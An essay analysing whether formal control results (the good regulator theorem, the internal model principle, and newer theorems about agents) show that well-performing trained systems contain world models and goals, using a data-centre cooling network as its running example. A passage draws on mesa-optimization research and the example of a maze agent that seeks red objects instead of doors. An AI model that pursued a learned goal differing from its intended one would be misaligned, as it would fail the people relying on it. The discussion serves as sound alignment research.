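# Do formal results on regulators and free energy imply that trained systems have goals?

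## The inference from good control to goals

Several theorems link successful control of a system to information about that system. The best known is the good regulator theorem, from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Control theorists added the internal model principle in 1976, and since 2024 machine learning researchers have proved related theorems about AI agents. The free energy principle, a theory of self-maintaining systems that came out of neuroscience, often appears in the same discussions.

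Some readers of this work go further and conclude that any AI system that performs well enough must have a model of its world and act on goals. John Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), for example, led one commenter to conclude that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will "build, remember, and use internal models of their environments". The commenter added that the networks would do this for something resembling expected utility maximisation, which means choosing the action with the best average outcome on some scale of value. Whether the mathematics supports this conclusion depends on what each theorem assumes and on what "model" and "goal" mean in it.

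### A network that cools a data centre

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that ran the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China. The network takes in about 80 numbers, including the temperatures and humidities in the aisles and the power the servers draw. It outputs a fan speed and a valve opening for each cooling unit, or 22 numbers for a room with 11 units.

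This mapping is the network's policy. A policy is the rule that gives a system's action for each situation, whatever mechanism produces it; "fans at 80% when the aisle is above 24°C, otherwise at 50%" is a simple one. The network's policy came from reinforcement learning, not from hand-written rules. This training method adjusts a network towards actions that earn a higher numerical score, called the reward. The reward here is a constant minus penalties for fan speed, valve opening and air that is too warm. In operation, the network cut the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' by 14–21%, and the rooms stayed within their temperature limits throughout more than 2,000 hours.

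Does the network's success show that it has learned how the building behaves, or that it wants to keep the servers cool?

The conventional PID controllers that the network replaced give some reason for caution. Each set its cooling unit's output from the current temperature error, the running total of past errors and the error's rate of change. In successive 14-day trials, the PID controllers and the network both kept the cold aisles below 25°C. Both were therefore regulators, meaning systems whose actions keep some outcome within a desired range, or keep its variation small, despite disturbances. For example, if a surge of computing would push an aisle from 22°C to 28°C and the cooling units hold it at 23°C, they regulate its temperature. The network used less energy, but the PID controllers kept the temperature in range with only a little arithmetic and hand-tuned constants, and few people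 would say that a PID controller wants anything.

Controllers that work in quite different ways can also achieve similar success. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a Google system whose networks predict, every five minutes, how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. From the combinations that meet its safety constraints, the system selects the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Energy savings averaged around 30%. Another method, model predictive control, repeatedly optimises a plan over an explicit model of the plant. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that this method cut costs at Google's data centres by 17.9%. Both controllers predict outcomes before selecting actions because engineers built them that way.

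The Chinese network is harder to classify. Zhan and colleagues trained a separate model of the room's thermal dynamics and used its representations to shape the policy, but the policy need not predict temperatures when it runs. The three savings figures have different baselines, so they do not rank the methods, and no savings figure could identify the mechanism that produced the savings.

### Four steps

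The inference from performance to goals has four steps:

1. The system controls its surroundings well, or performs its task well.
2. So it contains a world model: information from which one can predict the results of actions in its environment.
3. So it uses that model to choose its actions.
4. So it has goals of its own.

Each formal result bears on only some of these steps, and most of the mathematics concerns the move from the first to the second. The good regulator theorem and the internal model principle both show that a successful regulator is, or contains, a model in some sense. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reconstruct the workings of an agent's environment from the agent's choices, given that it succeeds at many multi-step goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) concerns what an agent must remember to do well, on average,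 at a range of prediction tasks.

Step 3 has much less support. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Wentworth's essay goes further, but only under strict conditions. His regulator must decide optimally, receive its information in at least two stages, store as little as possible between them, and face a sufficiently varied set of later tasks.

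As for step 4, all these proofs assume a goal. Conant and Ashby assume an outcome whose variation the regulator minimises, Wentworth assumes a utility function, and Richens and colleagues study policies that receive each goal as an input. A proof that assumes what counts as success cannot show, without further argument, that the system has a goal of its own. The free energy principle starts instead from the persistence of a system over time, so it needs separate treatment.

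### Four quantities

Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution is. For a variable X whose values have probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). An aisle that is equally likely to be at any of four temperatures has an entropy of 2 bits. An aisle that is always at 22°C has an entropy of zero, and so does one that is always at 45°C, because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the temperatures, not on the temperatures themselves.

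Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose the server load takes four levels equally often, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and the fan speed reveals only whether the load is in the upper or lower half. Knowing the fan speed leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the load, so their mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

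An environment's transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. For a warm aisle with the fans on high, it might give a 0.9 chance that the aisle is cool five minutes later and a 0.1 chance that it is still warm. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any estimate of the transition function whose entries are all within some error ε of the true values. With ε = 0.05, the estimate of the 0.9 probability could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95.

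Regret is how far a policy's success rate falls short of the best possible policy's. If the best policy reaches a goal in 80% of attempts and the actual one in 72%, the shortfall is 8 percentage points, or a tenth of the best policy's rate. Richens and colleagues use the fraction, here 0.1, and call it the failure rate.

### What "has a model" can mean

In the weakest sense, a system has a model of something if its states correlate with that thing. A thermometer qualifies, and so do fans that speed up when servers work harder. Correlations inside a neural network can be far more elaborate, and researchers look for them with probes, which are simple functions trained to predict a feature of the world from the network's internal activity. But a successful probe does not show that the feature affects the output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and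 Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network in which one part of an internal layer holds a model of the world but the output depends entirely on the other part, so a probe would find a model that could be deleted without changing the output.

A second sense concerns what an outsider can infer from behaviour. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer can learn about an environment from its optimal policy. In a world with four states and two actions in each, there are 2⁴ = 16 policies that assign one action to each state. If every possible transition function is equally likely at the start, each policy is optimal in an equal share of worlds. Learning which policy is optimal therefore cuts the range of possible worlds to a sixteenth, a gain of 4 bits. With n states and m actions, the gain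 is n log₂ m bits.

Four bits barely constrain the 24 independent probabilities needed to fully describe the four-state world. Richens and colleagues recover much more because they require the agent to succeed at a large family of goals. Their procedure offers the agent either-or goals and infers the transition probabilities from the alternatives it pursues.

Information can be recoverable from a system that does no modelling. Suppose someone worked out a good action for every situation and every goal in the family, and stored the answers in an enormous table. The table would have low regret, so the procedure would extract a world model from it. But running the table only involves looking up the right row. Li and colleagues use a similar case, a program that predicts noughts-and-crosses positions perfectly from a stored list of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such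 a program has a model of the game.

Step 3 needs the third sense, a representation that the system uses, and the way to test for one is to alter it and observe what the system does. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron is still not a world model as step 2 defines it, because it represents a present state of affairs and does not predict the results of actions. The corresponding experiment on the cooling network would be to find internal variables that represent the temperature an action would produce, alter them, and check whether the fans respond as if the forecast had changed.

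### What "has a goal" can mean

People often describe a system's goal as what its designers wanted, or as the objective they trained it on. For the cooling network, that objective is the reward formula. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised for from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. Their example is a bottle cap, which holds water in because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does not search. Similarly, the reward formula is used to set the network's parameters during training, but the trained network does not use it to produce outputs.

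A goal may instead be part of an observer's description of a system. In as-if attribution, an observer describes a system as having beliefs or goals because its behaviour fits that description, without claiming that any part of the system stores them. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) treats a thermostat's goal this way. The observer decides that the room should stay between 19°C and 25°C, and a different observer might choose a different range for the same device. Hubinger and colleagues allow that even a bottle cap has a "behavioural objective" of this kind, though only the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap.

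Such descriptions can be useful for prediction, but a system's behaviour usually fits more than one. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse running towards cheese is after this piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger. The cooling network raises the same difficulty. "Protect the servers", "keep the air cool" and "keep the sensor readings low" fit its record about equally well, and would predict different behaviour only in a case such as a sensor standing directly in a stream of cold air. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they extend the point to studies of a network's internals, since someone must still decide how to describe what a probe finds. This seems right about descriptions, but it is a weaker objection to experiments that change an internal state and record what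 the system then does, because the result doesn't depend on what one calls the state.

Experiments of that sort look for a stored goal, an internal state that represents an outcome and steers action towards it, so that changing the state changes what the system pursues. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes interventions to distinguish systems that store goal information from those that only appear to have goals. By this definition, a stored goal can be very simple. A thermostat's dial is one, because turning it from 21°C to 23°C changes the temperature at which the thermostat keeps the room. But a person sets the dial, and Step 4 is the stronger claim that a system ends up with stored goals that nobody entered and that it carries from one situation to the next. Hubinger and colleagues' "mesa-objective" is a demanding version, an objective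 that a trained network applies in its own internal search through possible outputs or plans. In the cooling network, a stored goal might be a value that represents the 25°C limit, where changing the value to 23°C would make the network cool the room further. If no such state exists, the network may be a large collection of learned responses that scored well in training.

### Why the answer matters

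The answer affects whether we should expect capable systems to pursue goals outside their training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Training cannot distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent that seeks red things would navigate just as skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door. If all four steps held, strong performance alone would be a reason to expect stored goals in capable systems, and so to worry about mismatches like this one. If step 3 or step 4 fails, that expectation needs separate evidence, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system with the wrong internal goal could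 behave well whenever good behaviour served that goal, and that a system that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes of the network's internal activity.

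## The good regulator theorem and what its proof shows

Engineers often build a model of a system before they design a controller for it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that such a model is necessary. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, puts the paper's citations at over 1,700, and James Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, reviews it for a collection of foundational papers in complexity science. But the theorem that Conant and Ashby prove is much weaker than their title suggests.

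### The set-up and the theorem

The proof involves three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome. S varies at random with fixed probabilities. S and R together determine Z, which Conant and Ashby write as Z = ψ(R, S). In a server room, S could be the servers' load, R the fan speed, and Z the temperature of the aisle.

Mathematically, a regulator is a set of probabilities, p(R|S), for each action in each state. For example, when the load is medium, a regulator may always run the fans at 60%, or it may toss a coin to choose between 40% and 60%. These probabilities, the probabilities of the states and the function ψ together determine how often each outcome occurs, and so the entropy H(Z). Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as minimal H(Z), so a regulator is optimal if no other could make H(Z) lower.

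Conant and Ashby considered two other definitions of success. In the first, the analyst names a set of good outcomes, and the regulator succeeds if the outcome always falls in that set. Their example is a hunter who must hit a pheasant whatever the wind and the bird's angle of flight. The second applies to numerical outcomes and requires their root-mean-square, a measure of their typical size, to be small. Conant and Ashby preferred entropy because it also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

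Conant and Ashby's title states that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that ...". They prove that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, R = h(S), so the regulator always takes the same action when the system is in a given state. This makes it a model by their definition, which counts a regulator as a model if its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

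### The proof in a server aisle

The main step in the proof is a lemma stating that, in any given state, an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes. Harwood illustrates it with three states, three actions and three outcomes. A simplified server aisle can reproduce the numbers. Suppose the three loads are equally likely and the aisle's temperature depends on load and fan speed as follows.

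| Server load | Fans at 40% | Fans at 60% | Fans at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22°C | 22°C | 20°C |
| Medium | 24°C | 22°C | 20°C |
| High | 24°C | 24°C | 22°C |

Take a regulator that runs the fans at 40% under low load and 80% under high load, and tosses a coin between 40% and 60% under medium load. The aisle is at 22°C with probability 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, and at 24°C with probability 1/6. The entropy is

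H(Z) = (5/6) log₂(6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6 ≈ 0.65 bits.

If the coin is biased so that the regulator picks 60% nine times out of ten at medium load, the probability of 22°C rises to 29/30 and the entropy falls to 0.21 bits. If the regulator always picks 60% at that load, the aisle is always at 22°C and the entropy is zero.

This works because making a distribution more uneven lowers its entropy. Suppose outcome a has probability p and outcome b has a probability q that is no larger. If one moves an amount δ of probability from b to a, the entropy changes at the rate

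dH/dδ = log₂[(q − δ)/(p + δ)],

which is negative for any positive δ, because the fraction is below one. So whenever a regulator mixes two actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state, someone could improve it by shifting probability towards the action whose outcome is already more common overall. A regulator that anyone can improve is not optimal, which proves the lemma.

The lemma still allows some randomness. At low load, running the fans at 40% or 60% gives 22°C, so a regulator could choose between the two at random and H(Z) would stay at zero. Conant and Ashby replace every such random choice with a fixed one. The outcomes don't change, so the regulator is still optimal, and it now takes exactly one action in each state. They call this the simplest kind of optimal regulator, and the theorem follows.

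The example has two rules that are equally successful and equally simple by Conant and Ashby's definition. One runs the fans at 40%, 60% and 80% for low, medium and high load. The other runs them at 60%, 60% and 80%. With the first rule, anyone who knows the fan speed can work out the load, so the mutual information between the two is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With the second, a speed of 60% could mean a low or medium load, and the mutual information is only 0.92 bits. Conant and Ashby's abstract describes the regulator as "isomorphic with the system being regulated", which would normally mean a one-to-one correspondence. The second rule has no such correspondence because it uses the same fan speed for two different loads.

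### When the best action never changes

A more powerful cooling system takes this further. Suppose it produces these temperatures, again with equally likely loads.

| Server load | Fans at 40% | Fans at 60% | Fans at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20°C | 20°C | 20°C |
| Medium | 22°C | 20°C | 20°C |
| High | 24°C | 22°C | 20°C |

Someone could now set the fans to 80% and disconnect every sensor. The aisle would always be at 20°C, so H(Z) would be zero and the regulator would be optimal. R would also be a function of S, since a function may give the same value for every input. But the fan speed would never vary, so it would carry no information about the load.

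The rule that uses 40%, 60% and 80% also keeps this aisle at 20°C, and its fan speed carries the full 1.58 bits. Both rules satisfy the theorem, so it sets no minimum on how much a good regulator's actions reveal about the system. Harwood thinks it isn't sensible to call a constant regulator a model, and concludes that the theorem is better understood as a result about random variables and entropy. Thobani makes the same point in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, using the example of a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in. The example is part of a wider argument that such definitions of "model" are too permissive.

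Even if a regulator's actions fully reveal the load, it may lack the kind of world model that the inference to goals requires, which is information that predicts the results of actions. In the first aisle, the 40–60–80 rule depends only on the three of the table's nine entries that give 22°C for the speeds it uses. The other six could be changed to any temperatures, and the rule would still hold the aisle at 22°C. So the rule contains no information about what would happen if the fans ran at 80% under low load. It specifies only what to do in each state, which is all the theorem requires.

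### "Every" and "simplest"

The regulator that tosses a coin at low load in the first aisle does as well as any regulator could, but its action is not a function of S. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such cases in their comments on the proof, writing that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands" (the systems being regulated), but that the exceptions are all "unnecessarily complex". So the proof covers only some good regulators, and the "every" in the title is wrong even by the paper's own definition of a model. Virgo and colleagues make this criticism and credit earlier blog posts by Wentworth and by the mathematician John Baez, who wrote his in 2016. Baez had trouble finding a clear statement of the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion, and wrote down his guess at its core.

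Engineers choosing among designs can reasonably prefer the one without the coin toss. That preference is harder to justify for a trained system, because a reward that depends only on the aisle's temperature is the same with or without the coin toss, so training has no pressure to remove it. Thobani also points out that a noise-free regulator could take more work to build than a slightly noisy one, in which case "simplest" would be a misleading name for it.

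The theorem's restriction to optimal regulators is a bigger problem. The lemma's proof shows that a regulator which mixes outcomes could do better, so the lemma applies only to regulators that could not. If the fans in the first aisle run at the wrong speed in 1% of medium-load periods, H(Z) is about 0.03 bits. Most engineers would be happy with that performance, but the theorem does not cover it. Trained systems usually perform well but are seldom optimal, and Conant and Ashby give no version of the result for nearly optimal regulators.

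### What the regulator can see

Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that receives information about disturbances, such as snow at an airport, while the same disturbances act on the rest of the system. But their proof describes the regulator by p(R|S), the probability of each action given the system's state. Wentworth explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that this assumes the regulator sees the state perfectly. A regulator that copied its input to its output would count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was.

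Wentworth shows that the proof still holds when the regulator sees only sensor data, provided the data are enough to determine S exactly. The simplest optimal regulator's action is still a function of S, so it behaves just like a regulator that first works out S and then decides. It need not work out S internally, though, since a lookup table from sensor readings to fan speeds would give identical behaviour.

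If the data leave some doubt about S, the original proof does not apply. Wentworth proved a result for regulators that maximise expected utility under such doubt, but was unsure whether it held for regulators that minimise entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves a version for that case.

These limits matter for AI because agents rarely see the whole state of their environment. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that agents with memory and partial observations violate the theorem's assumptions, and uses Virgo and colleagues' newer theorem instead. Li and colleagues took the idea of a model as a structure-preserving map partly from Conant and Ashby, but they think the theorem itself has little bearing on neural networks because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

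### Reliable failure

Entropy doesn't depend on which temperatures occur, so a regulator can be optimal and still produce a bad outcome. Harwood repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, of a thermostat that almost always brings the room to 350°F (about 177°C).

Minimizing entropy can also make the outcome worse. Suppose a cooling system cannot get an aisle below 30°C at high load, but can hold it anywhere from 22°C to 30°C at low and medium load. A sensible operator would keep it at 22°C whenever possible. If the three loads are equally likely, the aisle would be at 22°C two-thirds of the time and at 30°C otherwise, giving an entropy of 0.92 bits. Letting the aisle heat up to 30°C at every load reduces the entropy to zero, so a regulator that does this is optimal in Conant and Ashby's sense, even though it overheats the servers when it could keep them cooler.

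Conant and Ashby knew that their three definitions of success are not always equivalent, and remarked that a mathematician could devise examples. Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that they may have thought the hard part was keeping the outcome within a narrow range, and that the location of the range was a matter of choice. That is plausible for a thermostat with a working dial, but it doesn't help in the overheating aisle, where the only temperature the system can hold at every load is the wrong one.

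### Regulators that work by feedback

Harwood introduces the theorem with a thermostat that measures outside temperature fluctuations (S) and heats or cools the room accordingly. In a comment on the post, Richard Kennaway objects that ordinary thermostats measure the temperature of the room (Z) and have no information about S except through its effect on Z. The same is true of any controller that senses the variable it controls, including the PID controllers that the neural network replaced in the Chinese data centre. Kennaway concludes that the theorem applies to none of them.

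Conant and Ashby expected readers to raise this. They distinguish error-controlled regulation, which responds after the outcome has begun to go wrong, from cause-controlled regulation, which responds to the disturbance directly. A cow has both kinds. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when icy air blows past it, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its blood temperature rises without falling first.

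They reply that an error-controlled regulator still gets information about the disturbance, but later and only after it has passed through the system. They consider this kind of regulation inferior because it needs an error to respond to and so can never bring H(Z) to zero. They say that the rest of the paper is about cause-controlled regulation, though much of it holds for error-controlled regulation too. After the proof, they state that the theorem applies equally well to both kinds, since they never mention the inputs to the regulator and the system in the proof.

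For a thermostat, this reply works only if one relabels the variables. Let S be the room's current temperature and Z its temperature a minute later. The regulator then senses S, and Harwood suggests linking many such steps to represent a feedback loop. But the proof changes the regulator's probabilities while holding the probabilities of S fixed. In a feedback loop, the current temperature depends on what the heater did a minute ago, so changing the regulator also changes how often each value of S occurs. Conant and Ashby allow the probabilities of S to drift slowly, but they do not cover probabilities that respond to the regulator.

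The relabelled conclusion would in any case be only that the heater's setting is a function of the room's present temperature. Many thermostats don't meet even that condition. A thermostat that switches the heat on at 20°C and off at 21°C may have it on or off at 20.5°C, depending on which limit the room reached last.

Another commenter defends the theorem by arguing that it concerns optimal control, and PID controllers are not optimal in general. This is a fair answer to the thermostat counterexample, but it also means that the theorem gives no reason to expect a model in the controllers people actually use, or in a trained network that performs about as well as those controllers. Systems that act without sensing their results, such as washing machines, fit the theorem's diagram better.

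### The brain, and AI world models

Conant and Ashby had the brain in mind from the start, as well as airports. Others had suggested that the brain works by building models of its environment, and they hoped that proving it must do so would found a "theoretical neurology". Their abstract gives a conditional corollary, that the brain must form models so far as it is to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival. In the last paragraph they almost drop this condition, writing that "there can no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment".

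The theorem cannot show that the brain must model its surroundings. To apply it, one would have to show that the brain exactly minimises the entropy of some outcome, has access to the relevant state of the world, and responds without any randomness that leaves the outcome unchanged. Conant and Ashby offer no evidence on any of these points. Even if all three held, the theorem would imply only that the brain's responses are a function of the state of the world, which could also be true of a simple reflex. Brains may well contain rich models of their surroundings, but the evidence has to come from studying brains.

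People still use the theorem in its stronger form. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) responds to the argument that sophisticated machines must be conscious because good regulators contain models. It rejects the claim that having a model implies consciousness, noting that nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious, but it accepts without reservation that regulation requires an internal model.

In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) propose the theorem as a basis for world models in AI. In their restatement, a good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system. Their ideal is a one-to-one match between the regulator's states and the system's, which they rely on closed-loop feedback to achieve. They also explore how such a regulator would cope with difficult conditions, such as signals that build up and arrive in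 unpredictable bursts.

This may be a reasonable approach to designing AI systems, but the 1970 proof doesn't support its starting point. The fans fixed at 80% are an optimal regulator with no feedback, no one-to-one match and no approximation. Alicea and colleagues also don't infer goals from good regulation. They describe intelligence as "embodied non-purposeful good regulation" and warn that behaviour often looks purposeful when it is not.

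### Where the goal enters

A goal could enter Conant and Ashby's argument only through the definition of success. The analyst chooses the outcome variable and the standard for judging it before the proof begins, and the proof does not require the regulator to represent either.

In the first aisle, a different choice of Z can turn a good regulator into a bad one without any change inside the controller. Under the 40–60–80 rule the temperature is always 22°C, so the rule is optimal with temperature as Z. But if the person analysing the room cares about steady noise and takes the fans' sound level as Z, the same rule produces three sound levels equally often. H(Z) is then 1.58 bits, the worst possible score for three levels. Fans fixed at 60% would have an entropy of zero for noise and 0.92 bits for temperature.

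## The internal model principle and the charge of triviality

Conant and Ashby's theorem covers a single choice of action and fits feedback controllers badly. The internal model principle applies to feedback controllers that run over time. It began with linear systems, whose equations only add variables or multiply them by constants. In *The internal model principle of control theory*, Wonham and Francis (1976) proved that a feedback controller in such a system must contain a copy of the process that generates a disturbance if it is to cancel that disturbance exactly and keep doing so when the equipment differs slightly from its specification.

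### Adding an integrator

Suppose a server aisle is x degrees above its target temperature. The servers warm it at a rate d, the cooling units change its temperature at a rate u, and some of any excess warmth leaks away by itself. The temperature then changes at the rate

x′ = −x + u + d.

Let d be constant at 1 degree per minute. With no cooling, the aisle would settle 1 degree too warm.

A proportional controller cools in proportion to the error, for example u = −9x. Then x′ = −10x + 1, and the aisle settles at x = 0.1. Changing the 9 to 99 reduces the error to 0.01, but no multiplier reduces it to zero, because at x = 0 the controller would do nothing and the servers would warm the aisle again.

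An integrator solves the problem by keeping a running total of the error. Call the total w, let it grow at the rate w′ = 9x, and set u = −9x − w. The total keeps changing as long as there is any error, so the aisle can settle only at x = 0, and there w must equal 1 to cancel the servers' heat. If both x and w start at zero, then

x(t) = (e^(−t) − e^(−9t))/8.

The error rises to about 0.08 degrees in the first 20 seconds and then falls back towards zero, while w rises towards 1, reaching 0.99 after five minutes. By then nearly all the cooling comes from the integrator rather than the proportional part.

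A designer who knew that d was 1 could get the same result without an integrator, by setting u = −9x − 1. The two controllers give different results when something changes. The table gives the error, in degrees, that each controller leaves.

| Controller | Heat as expected (d = 1) | More heat (d = 1.2) | Cooling units at half strength (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, u = −9x | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
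| Fixed correction, u = −9x − 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Integrator, u = −9x − w | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What the controller copies

A constant disturbance satisfies the equation d′ = 0. When the error is zero, the integrator's state w satisfies the same equation, w′ = 0, so it can stay at any value, just as the disturbance can. In this sense, the controller contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics.

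That is a very modest model. It contains nothing about the servers, how fast heat leaks out of the aisle, or the effect of the cooling units. When the units run at half strength, w settles at 2 although the heat is still 1, because w is whatever effort turns out to be needed. Nobody could use w to predict how a different fan speed would change the temperature, so this is not the kind of world model that the inference to goals requires. The integrator does not represent the target either. The target enters through x, which is the measured temperature minus the desired one, and an operator can change the target without touching the integrator.

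The copy is more interesting when the disturbance varies. Suppose the servers' heat varies as d = sin t, which obeys d″ = −d (d″ is the rate at which d′ changes). The integrator leaves an error that swings by 0.08 degrees either way. To remove it, an engineer can replace w with a variable v that obeys v″ = −v + 10x′, and set u = −9x − v. Once the error is zero, v″ = −v, so the controller contains an oscillator that follows the same equation as the heat and swings in step with it.

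The controller needs something like an oscillator because, when the error is zero, the sensor reading stays constant while the cooling must keep rising and falling to match the heat. The controller must therefore generate that pattern itself. If it could also measure the servers' heat directly, it could follow that measurement and would need no oscillator.

Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regulation without calibration* that much of the success of integrators comes from needing no calibration, since the equation w′ = 0 has no constants to tune. An oscillator does need tuning, and if the heat swings 10% faster than the oscillator above, an error of about 0.02 degrees returns. Sepulchre and colleagues consider exact copies of richer signals unrealistic, and doubt that a variable environment has a true set of constants for a controller to match.

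*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) shows, in a modern version of the linear result, that a stabilising controller regulates the system robustly if and only if it incorporates all the parts of the outside signal that do not die out by themselves. Under a constant disturbance d, for example, a linear controller that answers a steady error with k times as much cooling leaves an error of d/(1 + k). This error is zero for every d only if the response to a steady error grows without limit, which requires an integrator.

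The forum post *some remarks on regulator theorems no one asked for* proves the principle in a few lines for a linear system with a single error signal, and concludes that the result merely shows that one notion of "containing a model" is equivalent to another. That verdict is harsh, because the equivalence links zero error, which anyone can measure from outside, to a component that an engineer can find in the controller. For linear systems, we can therefore soundly infer structure from performance, provided that the performance is perfect and robust and the controller senses only the error. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) notes that nonlinear versions of the principle need extra structural conditions, and that no complete analogue with the same guarantees is generally available.

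### Wonham's general version

Wonham also looked for a version that would not depend on linear equations. Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, worked with abstract automata, and Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, uses only sets and functions, with time advancing in steps. The total system has three parts: the controller, the plant that it controls, and an "exosystem", the outside world that generates the disturbance or the signal to be tracked. The exosystem follows its own rule, whatever the other two parts do. Wonham makes four assumptions:

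1. **Internal stability.** From any starting point, the total system ends up in a set of states where each exosystem state goes with exactly one state of the controller and plant.
2. **Perfect regulation.** All these final states lie in a target set, such as the states with zero error.
3. **Error feedback.** While the system is in the target set, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
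4. **Detectability.** Any two exosystem states eventually lead to different sequences of controller states.

The conclusion is that, in the target set, the controller follows a rule of its own, that this rule reproduces the exosystem's, and that the map from exosystem states to controller states is injective (no two exosystem states share a controller state). In the aisle, constant heats of 1, 2 and 3 lead to integrator totals of 1, 2 and 3, and each total then stays constant, like the heat.

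The assumptions already contain much of this. Internal stability gives the map from exosystem states to controller states, and error feedback gives the controller's own rule. As Thobani observes, only injectivity is left to prove, and the proof is short. Suppose two different exosystem states mapped to the same controller state. By error feedback, all later controller states would then be the same in both cases. But detectability requires the two sequences of controller states to differ, so the map must be injective. The copying follows because the controller states in effect relabel the exosystem states.

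The proof uses regulation only to place the system in the target set, where error feedback applies. No step uses any effect of the controller on the plant. The analyst chooses the target set, as with the outcome variable in Conant and Ashby's proof.

Wonham's second result is less open to the charge of circularity. It requires regulation to stay perfect when the system's parameters vary, rather than assuming error feedback. If the variations are rich enough to take the exosystem and plant through all their possible states, the controller's next state can depend only on its own present state, and error feedback follows. The result depends on this assumption of rich variation, which Wonham calls crucial. Wonham is also modest about the principle's scope, and leaves learning, adaptation and "real" problem-solving intelligence as open questions.

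In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) object to two of the assumptions. They call the error feedback assumption quite strong, because a controller that keeps a noisy system within a margin of its target must keep reacting to the noise. They also find the one-to-one match in internal stability hard to motivate in practice. Without it, they can still show that the controller's dynamics reflect those of the total system, but not that they reflect those of the exosystem alone. They add that the "model" in these theorems is a map that an outside observer uses to describe the system, and that it need not correspond to any mechanism inside the system.

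### A bicycle and a rock

Thobani argues that the principle's definition of a model is so permissive that it covers things nobody would call models. The first example is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, described by its height and the change in height at the next step. The plant is the frame, the controller is the spring, and regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. Each change in height is half the previous one until the change falls below 0.1, after which the ground is flat. If the height starts at zero and the first change is 0.8, the heights are 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55, and the height then stays at 1.55.

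If each height gives the spring a different length, the spring's states match the ground's one to one. Since the ground follows a fixed rule, so does the spring. Thobani checks that all four of Wonham's assumptions hold, even though the spring matches the ground only because the ground is pushing on it.

The physics of the example is doubtful. On flat ground a spring carries the same weight at any altitude, so it would have the same length on a high plateau as on a low one. A float in a water tank would better illustrate the point about models, because its height does follow the water level.

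One reply is to require that the controller can run without input. The spring fails this requirement, because if someone lifts the bicycle, the spring extends fully and no longer carries information about the ground. The integrator meets it. If someone disconnects the aisle's sensor so that the error always reads zero, w stays at 1 and keeps cancelling the heat. Thobani accepts that the requirement would exclude the bicycle, but replies that people who cite the principle, for example as proof that brains need internal models, would then have to show that their own cases meet the requirement.

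Thobani's second example meets the requirement anyway. Waves reach a beach at regular times, alternately high and low. A high first wave throws a rock far up the beach, while a low one drags it to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. The rock is radioactive, and its emissions change reliably, so they can serve as a clock.

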